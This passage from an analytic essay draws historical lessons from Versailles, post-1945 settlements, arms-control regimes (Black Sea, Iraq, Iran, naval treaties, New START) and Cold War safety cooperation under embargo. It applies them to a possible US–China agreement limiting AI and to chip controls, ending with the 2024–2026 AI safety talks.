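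Mantoux also blamed Keynes's book for part of the failure. He argued that it convinced British and American readers that the treaty was unjust, which made their governments reluctant to enforce it. The United States never ratified the treaty, and a promised Anglo-American guarantee to defend France lapsed as a result. If Mantoux is right, harsh terms can fail because the countries imposing them lose confidence in them, whatever the loser feels. An AI agreement that depended on several governments maintaining an embargo could fail in the same way if the public in some of those countries came to see it as unfair.

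### Whether resentment brought it down

The claim that Versailles caused the next war combines three claims: that the terms were harsh, that Germans resented them, and that this resentment broke the settlement. Historians still disagree about how harsh the terms were. They were heavier than those France faced in 1815 or 1871, but Germany kept its unity and most of its industry, and several small states replaced the Russian Empire to its east. Gerhard Weinberg has argued that this left Germany potentially stronger in Europe than before the war.

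Germans clearly resented the treaty. Philipp Scheidemann resigned as head of government rather than sign it, and politicians of nearly every party condemned it. Germans particularly hated Article 231, which made Germany responsible for the losses caused by its aggression. Most read it as a declaration of their country's guilt, though Marks notes that the word "guilt" doesn't appear in it. Many also didn't think their army had lost, since it was still on foreign soil when the fighting stopped. Some of the resentment was therefore about the defeat, and milder terms might not have prevented that resentment.

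It is much harder to show that the resentment caused the settlement to fail, because the resentment persisted while German policy changed several times. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, wanted to revise the treaty as much as his critics did, and he pursued that aim by cooperating. Germany accepted its western border in the Locarno agreements of 1925 and joined the League of Nations the next year with a permanent seat on its council.

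In December 1929 German nationalist parties, including the Nazis, held a referendum on a law to reject war guilt and make it a crime for ministers to sign new reparations agreements. Only 13.8 percent of the electorate voted for it. The government had urged opponents to stay at home, so the result is a poor measure of how many Germans disliked the Versailles treaty. But it suggests that few were ready to act on that dislike while the economy was still fairly sound.

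The Nazis' share of the vote was 2.6 percent in 1928, 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932, when unemployment was above 5 million. Over the same period, the victors were lifting the treaty's terms. The last occupying troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years early. Reparations payments stopped in 1931, and a conference at Lausanne effectively cancelled them in July 1932, six months before Hitler took office. The German economy explains the timing much better than the treaty. Hitler's aims also went well beyond reversing the treaty. In *Mein Kampf* he called a return to the borders of 1914 absurd and demanded land in the east.

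Two arguments for the resentment account remain. First, the Depression hit many countries, and in Germany it helped a party that had spent ten years blaming hardship on the treaty and the politicians who signed it. Resentment may have determined who benefited from the crisis, even if it didn't cause it. Second, the relief came too late for Stresemann and his allies, who might have gained from it in 1925 but could not in 1932. These arguments support the most plausible version of the claim, which is much weaker than the popular one.

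Reparations could also have done damage without causing resentment. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut spending and raised taxes during the slump, partly because foreign debts limited his choices and partly to show that Germany could not go on paying reparations. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues compared districts and found that the Nazis gained more where the cuts and tax rises were heavier. A one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a rise of a quarter to half a standard deviation in the Nazi vote. This fits Keynes's prediction better than an explanation based on wounded honour.

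### Germany and Japan after 1945

If harsher treatment produced more resentment, and more resentment produced less cooperation, the settlements imposed on Germany and Japan after 1945 should have failed disastrously. Germany lost about a quarter of its prewar territory, four armies divided the rest, and some 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe. Japan lost its entire empire after American bombing had destroyed most of its large cities, two of them with atomic weapons. Neither country negotiated its terms. The first American orders for Germany barred the occupiers from rebuilding its economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest.

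Yet West Germany joined NATO, the Western military alliance, ten years after Germany's surrender. Japan signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1951 and has remained an ally since the treaty took effect in April 1952. Attitudes that might have fed new resentment had not disappeared. In surveys by the American military government between late 1945 and the end of 1946, an average of 47 percent of Germans in the American zone described National Socialism as a good idea badly carried out.

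Historians usually point to five differences from 1919, and the other settlements help to show how much each might explain:

- **Occupation.** Allied soldiers ran the whole of both countries, so nobody could claim that the army had not lost. In 1918 the Allies stopped before entering most of Germany.
- **New governments.** The occupiers removed the old leaders and oversaw new constitutions. Germany changed its government in 1918 too, but the new leaders took the blame for a war that the old ones had lost.
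- **A common enemy.** Fear of the Soviet Union gave both sides a reason to rearm West Germany. France had no comparable threat to share with the victors in 1818, unless one counts revolution, and it still cooperated.
- **Aid.** West Germany received about $1.4 billion under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, and its creditors cancelled about half its foreign debts in 1953. But Germany also took in a great deal of foreign money in the 1920s, as loans that investors could refuse to renew.
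- **Early readmission.** West Germany was a founding member of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. France waited three years for readmission after 1815, and Germany seven after 1919.

The Coal and Steel Community also replaced the authority through which the Western allies had supervised the Ruhr's coal and steel since 1949. That authority had restricted only West Germany, whereas the community set common rules for six countries, including France. The French government still got a say over the industries that had armed Germany, and the Germans no longer had to accept an inferior position. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on AI would similarly place the United States and China under the same limits.

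East Germany is the closest thing to a comparison group. East Germans had suffered the same defeat under the same regime as West Germans, and they too got a new government and an enemy in common with their occupier. But the Soviet Union took far more factories and goods from its zone than the Western allies did from theirs, and it didn't let East Germans choose their leaders. When they rose against the government in June 1953, Soviet tanks put down the uprising. East Germany stayed at peace with its occupier for as long as West Germany did, but it left the Soviet alliance in 1990, within a year of the Berlin Wall's fall. United Germany stayed in NATO when it could have left. Defeat and occupation were enough to prevent a war of revenge, but willing cooperation seems to have needed better treatment afterwards. The West was also richer and freer for other reasons, so the comparison can't isolate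 the effect of that treatment.

### What the statistics measure

Four well-known settlements may not be typical, so political scientists have studied much larger samples. In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) examined 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, each involving at least a threat or show of force, and measured how long each pair stayed at peace afterwards. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements. Senese and Quackenbush (2003) had found the same using data ending in 1992.

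Senese and Quackenbush use deterrence to explain why imposed settlements can last longer than negotiated ones. After an imposed settlement, only the loser wants change, so only the loser must be deterred. A negotiated compromise can leave both sides dissatisfied, and each must then deter the other. An imposed peace can therefore last even if the loser remains resentful, but the winner must stay strong enough to deter it, which becomes harder if the loser recovers. Suzanne Werner, in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), found that shifts in relative power after a war were the main influence on whether fighting resumed, because a side that has grown stronger wants to renegotiate.

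*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) covers every period of peace after a ceasefire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. This benefit faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. According to an essay on E-IR, an international relations website, replacing the government also kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

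Lo and colleagues also found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. This contradicts *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003), which found that stronger agreements make peace last longer, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was. Fortna studied 48 ceasefires since 1946, and the provisions that helped included demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. In *Peace Time* (2004), she argued that such provisions work by changing what each side gains from war, reducing uncertainty and preventing accidents. Lo and colleagues extended her data back to 1914, so the two world wars may account for part of the disagreement. Enemies who distrust each other most may also write the most detailed agreements, which would make strong agreements look less useful than they are.

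The disagreement matters for AI because Fortna's provisions resemble verification and incident channels, while Lo and colleagues' result depends on replacing the loser's government. A new government installed by the victor may feel no resentment. Cases of regime change therefore can't show how a loser responds to harsh terms when its own leaders stay in charge, as they would in China or a rival company.

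Another weakness of the finding that imposed settlements last is that winners can usually dictate terms only after a decisive victory. Suppose 40 of 100 wars end decisively, and the winner dictates the terms in 32 of those and in 8 of the other 60. Suppose also that war returns after 10 percent of decisive victories and 40 percent of the other endings, whoever wrote the terms. War would then return after 16 percent of imposed settlements and 36 percent of the rest, even though imposing terms had no effect. If imposing terms instead raised the risk by 10 percentage points every time, war would return after 26 percent of imposed settlements, which would still look safer than the rest at 36 percent.

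Quackenbush and Venteicher tested this objection by including both settlement type and outcome type in their analysis. Settlement type still mattered, and outcome type had no significant effect. This answers the objection fairly well, but outcome types don't measure how badly a country lost. A gunboat incident in which one side yields and the destruction of a whole army may both count as victories. Most of the 2,973 disputes were also far smaller than the wars that the four settlements ended.

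Selection can also bias the results the other way. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke (2016) studied regime change imposed in peacetime as well as after wars, and concluded that it damages relations more often than it improves them. Over the following ten years, installing a new leader without new institutions led to more disputes between the two countries. Installing new institutions as well made no clear difference, and restoring a deposed leader led to fewer disputes. In 1815 the allies restored a deposed leader, Louis XVIII, to the French throne.

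Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, objects that states overthrow governments they are already quarrelling with, so these pairs would have had more disputes anyway. The control variables predict conflict too poorly to correct for that. The study also leaves out failed attempts at open regime change, for lack of data, and stops counting after ten years, which could hide a slow improvement. Hashimoto calls the harmful effects small, between half a percentage point and two percentage points of extra risk a year, but two points a year would add up to an extra risk of nearly one in five over a decade. He has an interest in the dispute as a co-author of the 2008 study, but he applies the same caution to his own side and thinks the historical record may not be enough to settle it.

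None of these studies measures how harsh the terms were. The usual data record only whether one side dictated the settlement or both negotiated it, according to an entry in the grant database Grantome for a project to collect better data. The lenient treaty that France received in 1814 and the surrender of Japan would both count as imposed. Studies can also lose the most important cases. The Correlates of War project's list of states, which many researchers use, treats Germany and Japan as losing their independence in 1945, so a study that follows the list strictly drops them just as their settlements begin.

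The studies also measure whether fighting resumes between the same two states, which can be a poor guide to cooperation. Hashimoto cites research showing that imposed regime change greatly increases the risk of civil war, and a country fighting a civil war is poorly placed to attack its conqueror. Barnhart finds that humiliated states often direct their aggression at third parties, which is compatible with a long peace between winner and loser. France after 1871 would count as a success because it had 43 years of peace with Germany, even though it spent half of them in or close to an alliance against Germany.

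Versailles would count as 20 years of peace between Germany and France if we measured only the time until the next war, but the settlement failed much earlier if judged by whether Germany did what it had agreed to do. The Allied commission in charge of reparations formally declared Germany in default on timber deliveries in December 1922, less than three years after the treaty took effect.

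## What arms control shows about imposed limits and cooperation under embargo

Inspectors can count ships, guns and missiles, so arms limits give more direct evidence than a long peace of whether a weaker side is keeping its promises. The record of arms control also shows how weaker sides cheat and how much the other side usually knows.

### Russia in the Black Sea

After Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 closed the Black Sea to warships. Russia and the Ottoman Empire could each keep only six steamships of up to 800 tons there, plus four smaller vessels, and neither could have a naval arsenal on the coast. Although the limits were the same for both, the Ottomans could keep a battle fleet on the other side of the straits and bring it in when war came, while Russia could not. Britain, France and Austria agreed separately to treat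 any breach as grounds for war.

Russia hid very little, since foreign consuls and merchants would soon have noticed a battleship. It openly subsidised a steamship company whose vessels could carry troops in wartime. Its foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, told other governments in 1856 that Russia was not sulking but collecting itself. He then spent fourteen years looking for a partner to help him remove the clauses, and tried France before settling on Prussia.

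In September 1870 Prussia captured the French emperor and surrounded Paris. Austria had lost its own war with Prussia four years earlier, and Britain wouldn't fight Russia alone. At the end of October Gorchakov, the Russian foreign minister, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea clauses of the 1856 Treaty of Paris. The powers met in London early the next year. They and Russia declared that no state may leave a treaty without the other parties' consent, and then they cancelled the clauses.

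The terms, the tsar and his foreign minister were the same in 1870 as in 1856, but the coalition behind the terms had broken up. Russian leaders had resented the restriction for fourteen years and complied because a breach risked war. Once free of it, Russia was slow to build warships. When it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877, it still had hardly any in the Black Sea and had to arm merchant steamers. Lack of money may explain the delay, but Russian leaders seem to have minded the restriction itself at least as much as the lack of ships.

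### Germany's training grounds abroad

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Most of the required disarmament took place. An Allied control commission worked in Germany from 1920 until January 1927 and oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and several million rifles.

The German army mainly hid expertise, which inspectors couldn't count. After Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations in 1922, the two armies set up secret schools on Soviet soil. German pilots trained at Lipetsk from 1925 and tank crews near Kazan from 1929, and chemists tested poison gas near Volsk. A company in The Hague designed submarines with support from the German navy. At home, the army disguised its forbidden general staff as an administrative office.

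Several German chancellors and foreign ministers knew at least the outlines of this, and French intelligence knew a good deal. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the Soviet connection on 3 December 1926. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors anyway. Scheidemann, who had resigned in 1919 rather than sign the treaty, then denounced the secret dealings in parliament. His speech helped bring down the government, but the schools stayed open.

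The Allies had some success with a conditional penalty. Under the treaty, they were due to leave the Cologne area in January 1925, but they stayed because inspectors had found violations. They completed the withdrawal a year later, after Germany had met some of their complaints and signed the Locarno agreements. The penalty worked for violations that inspectors could see inside Germany, but it did nothing about Lipetsk, where the Soviet hosts were also outcasts and had their own reasons to help. A country under a compute cap could likewise look for a partner country outside the agreement and train its models there.

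In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments. Hitler took office the next month. He closed the Soviet schools in 1933, and in March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's. The army already had plans to expand by 1932, so a democratic Germany would probably have broken or renegotiated the limit too, though its expansion would have been much smaller.

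### Iraq and the cheater's dilemma

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare everything and let inspectors supervise the destruction. In return, the Council promised to end the embargo on Iraqi oil. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, handled the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest.

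Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles and denied having a nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. That summer the government secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare, with no inspectors present, and kept poor records. In March 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons in this way. It did not admit having had biological weapons until August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

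Coerced inspection still achieved a great deal. The Special Commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and in 1996 demolished Iraq's main biological weapons factory. Iraq had largely complied with the demand to disarm but couldn't prove it. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq didn't simply confess. Each new admission showed that Iraq had lied before, which made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Pauly compares governments in this position to the fool in *King Lear*, whose masters whip him for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet.

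American policy made the dilemma worse. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he didn't want sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that giving up weapons would be enough to end them. These statements turned the resolution's conditional penalty into something closer to a standing burden. Pauly's assurance dilemma usually concerns a threat of future harm, but Iraq was already being harmed and needed to believe that the harm would stop.

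A leader who decides to confess also needs his officials to carry out the decision. According to a notice for Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*, Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully in August 1995, yet they kept acting as if they had something to hide. She attributes part of Iraq's behaviour to "principal-agent problems", in which subordinates have their own reasons not to do what the leader wants. An official who had lied to inspectors for four years might well fear both the inspectors and Saddam. A Chinese laboratory that had concealed an AI accident from Beijing would have a similar reason to keep concealing it, even after Beijing had decided to report such accidents.

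A little arithmetic shows why clean inspections did so little for Iraq. Suppose inspectors put the chance that a state is hiding weapons at *p*, and a search would find any hidden weapons with probability *d*. After a search that finds nothing, they should put the chance at:

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *d* is 0.6 and the state has no record of cheating, inspectors might start with a suspicion of 50 percent, which one clean search would lower to 29 percent. If they have caught the state lying, they might start at 90 percent, and the same search would lower that only to 78 percent. Six clean searches would bring even the 90 percent suspicion below 5 percent, provided each search had an independent chance of finding something. But inspectors who missed a weapon once because of how Iraq had hidden it would probably miss it again. Witnessed destruction or good records would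 have been far more convincing than further searches. Proving that a forbidden AI model had been deleted would be even harder, because a copy could survive anywhere.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the Special Commission to spy on Saddam's government. Inspectors from a successor body returned in November 2002, found no stockpiles and asked for proof that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax and nerve agents in 1991. Iraq offered interviews and dug up fragments of old bombs before the invasion began in March 2003.

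Perfect proof might not have prevented the war. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) sorts historians into two schools. The "security school" thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, in which case better evidence might have mattered. The "hegemony school" thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If that is right, Saddam was correct to expect punishment whatever he disclosed.

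### Libya after it gave up its weapons

Libya made the opposite choice in the same year. It held secret talks with Britain and the United States from March 2003, and in October the two countries intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts for its nuclear programme. In December Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew out the nuclear equipment within weeks, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

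Libya had been looking for a settlement since the 1990s, before the invasion of Iraq and the capture of the ship, which supporters of pressure credit for its disarmament. The UN had suspended its own sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that force and diplomacy worked together, and that it helped for Washington to demand a change in Gaddafi's policies rather than his removal.

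In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians from his troops, which had nothing to do with the weapons bargain. Gaddafi had also broken part of that bargain by not declaring artillery shells filled with mustard gas, which the new government found.

A few days after the bombing started, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. A leading country may think it has kept its promise because it punished the rival over something else, but a third country deciding whether to disarm will mainly notice that the rival complied and then lost power.

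### Iran before and after the strikes

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran cut its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, stopped enriching above 3.67 percent and accepted closer inspection. In return, it got relief from nuclear-related sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. His secretary of state listed twelve demands, many of them about missiles and Iran's allies abroad.

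Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then broke them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons need. This is the clearest support in the nuclear record for the view that penalties must be conditional, because the penalty returned while Iran was still complying. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in February 2026 that the withdrawal had "dealt a profound blow to trust", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). The editorial rejects this as an excuse. Iran also belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has its own inspection rules, and it built up far more enriched uranium than it could plausibly need for civilian purposes.

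Some of Iran's trouble with inspectors was older than the withdrawal and resembled Iraq's. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Explaining the material might have exposed earlier cheating. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, gives these dates in a later report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

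The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They also prevented inspectors from visiting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about that plant on 12 June, and the visit was due the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

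Grossi withdrew his inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been attacked, according to the IAEA (2025). But on 20 November the board demanded a full account of the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

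A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) notes. In June Grossi said an interim US-Iran deal required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

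By the start of December 2026, inspectors had not seen any of the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could verify where its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent was, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. None of this proves that Iran is building a weapon, and Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities.

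Iran gives several reasons for refusing inspections. In November it told the IAEA that they could not resume under American threats of further attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its mission in Vienna said that attackers could use what inspectors learned to choose targets. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

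Eslami's demand for a condemnation looks like a test for resentment, because a condemnation would not change Iran's military or economic position. Grossi had already said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear sites violates the UN Charter and the agency's statute, and that didn't satisfy Tehran. But Iran also has material demands. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, it wants the war formally ended and American agreement to its conditions on the naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets before it negotiates over its nuclear programme. It would therefore have reason to bargain over access even if it felt no resentment.

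US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in November that economic pain had made further strikes unnecessary. If the aim is to keep Iran from building a bomb, he may prove right, because the attacks removed much of what it would need. But the attacks did not produce safety cooperation, and the outside world now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the first strike.

### Limits that both sides negotiated

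If one-sidedness were the main reason limits fail, negotiated limits should do better. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's negotiators wanted 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60. American codebreakers had read their instructions and knew they would accept 60 percent.

The unequal ratio was a reasonable bargain for Japan. Its navy took about a third of the national budget, and the United States could have built far more ships in an open race. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which gave Japan the advantage near home. This case fits McGuire's claim that a weaker country accepts limits once it knows it would lose the race.

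Many Japanese officers nevertheless hated the ratio. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) contrasts Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who accepted the ratio because Japan couldn't afford to compete, with Katō Kanji, an admiral who demanded equality as a national right. After Japan accepted further limits in London in 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister. In 1933 and 1934 a new navy minister forced out the admirals who supported the treaties. Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the end of 1934 and was free of the limits two years later.

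Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty is probably the strongest example of resentment in the arms control record, because leaving hurt Japan. Japan needed the treaty to limit American shipbuilding, and in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 percent in one law. But the treaty's ship ratio had been just as unequal when Japan signed in 1922. Resentment of the ratio decided policy only after the people who felt it had taken control of the navy.

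In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work and the Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were running. The Soviet Union refused these unequal terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also cites secrecy, domestic politics and worsening relations. The United States then had a complete nuclear monopoly, a far bigger lead than any that McGuire hopes for in AI. Stalin still refused because he expected to end the monopoly, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

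New START, by contrast, gave both sides the same limits. From 2011 the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads and inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. When the United States wanted to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine made it hard for Russian inspectors to travel. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, objecting that the West was demanding access to Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Iran later made a similar complaint about the IAEA. Putin also promised to stay within the warhead limits, which lasted nearly six years longer than the inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

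| Limit | Same terms for both? | Did power shift? | Did a government change? | Most likely reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Black Sea fleet, 1856–1870 | Only on paper | Yes, France lost a war | Not in Russia | The enforcers could no longer act together |
| Germany's armed forces, 1920–1935 | No | Somewhat, as Allied resolve faded | Yes | Hitler's government, after enforcement had weakened |
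| Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018 | No, Iran traded limits for relief | Little | Yes, in Washington | The new president's decision to withdraw |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936 | No | Somewhat, towards Japan | Yes, within the navy and cabinet | Opponents of the ratio took control |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Yes | Little between the two | Yes, in Washington | The war in Ukraine and the breakdown that followed |

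Inequality doesn't explain these outcomes well, since an equal treaty also ended and the unequal ones lasted between three and fifteen years. Changes in who governs or who can enforce the terms explain the timing better. The limit ended in all five cases, so they can't show how often unequal limits survive. The NPT, which has survived, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal since 1970. In return for accepting unequal terms, the members without nuclear weapons got benefits that included access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

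### Safety knowledge under an embargo

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran an embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The embargo covered computers, machine tools and electronics as well as weapons, and Soviet leaders had little reason to think that good behaviour would end it. It is the closest historical case to the present chip controls on China.

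The United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration was fitting permissive action links to American weapons and wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American approach in a public speech, apparently so that Soviet officials would take note. In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to keep improving its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and to warn the other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear explosion. The agreement did not require either side to trust the other's engineering. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union at first said nothing, but within five months it had given foreign experts a detailed account and signed a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents.

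More demanding agreements also went ahead under the embargo, including the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and the intermediate-range treaty of 1987. In 1974 Congress refused to give the Soviet Union normal trading terms unless it let more of its citizens emigrate. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with Washington in protest but kept negotiating over missiles. This is strong evidence that a rival can be angry about trade and still cooperate to avoid disaster. It is weaker evidence for AI limits, because by then the two sides had roughly equal nuclear forces and the embargo wasn't keeping the Soviet Union behind in the weapons under discussion. By contrast, American chip controls restrict the same resource that an AI treaty would limit.

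*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when such sharing works by comparing American help to the Soviet Union and Russia with cases in which help failed, including with China. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A speech can convey the idea that a bomb should have an electronic lock. But to build an advanced lock into a particular warhead, engineers on both sides have to discuss how the warhead works, which risks giving away secrets. That requires long practical cooperation and a good deal of trust.

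The timing of the American cases fits his account. The simple exchanges took place at the height of the Cold War. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely together on securing warheads and nuclear material only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and while the United States was paying for much of the work. CoCom closed in 1994. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that warnings and general ideas can be shared under an embargo, but there is much less evidence that detailed technical help can.

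American and Chinese laboratories began their own exchanges in the mid-1990s, although the United States had suspended arms sales and civilian nuclear cooperation with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In Beijing in 1998, experts from both countries demonstrated methods of guarding nuclear material. The laboratories' programme stopped the next year because of suspicion of spying, after a committee of Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material later recovered, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

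*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), to which Ding also contributed, cites the Cold War precedent to argue that talks on AI can coexist with chip controls. It compares 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and finds at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Both sides worried, for example, about unreliable systems and about users who can't tell how a system works. Such agreement helps governments choose what to discuss. By Ding's reasoning, however, it would not be enough for a joint test that required engineers to open up their best models to each other, and such a test would depend on contacts begun years earlier on something simpler.

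## What US pressure on China has done to AI safety talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, about nineteen months after Washington began its chip controls. They have therefore taken all their official joint steps on AI safety under a partial embargo. The table lists those steps alongside the pressure each country put on the other during the same period.

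| Date | Pressure | Official safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking machines | None on AI |
| October–November 2023 | US tightens the chip controls | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | Controls stay in place | Geneva talks, without an agreement |
| November–December 2024 | US widens the controls, and China bans exports of some minerals to the US | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear use |
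| 2025 | Trade war, then a truce from late October | No official AI dialogue |
| January 2026 | US eases licensing for some chips | None |
| April–May 2026 | White House accuses Chinese actors of distillation | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue |
| Summer 2026 | US officials float sanctions over distillation and restrict imports of Chinese robots | None announced |
| September 2026 | Controls stay in place | First session of the dialogue, and agreement on an incident channel |
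| 10 November 2026 | Controls stay in place | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| 16–17 November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips, and China threatens countermeasures | None |
| 19 November 2026 | New rule takes effect | Shenzhen meeting, with an unwritten understanding on military AI |
| 24 November–1 December 2026 | US plans a 20 percent tariff, and China restricts exports of some robots | Dialogue session planned for 27 November, outcome unclear |

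### Geneva and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its chip controls. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The public statements were consistent with this. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* reports that the White House said its envoys had raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing said its envoys had rebuked Washington for "restrictions and pressure".

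This is the clearest case of chip controls hindering safety talks, though it is less clear that the talks would have achieved much without the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found warnings about extreme risks rather abstract, because they cared more about using AI in the economy. A delegation with little interest in AI safety might well have spent its time on a grievance instead.

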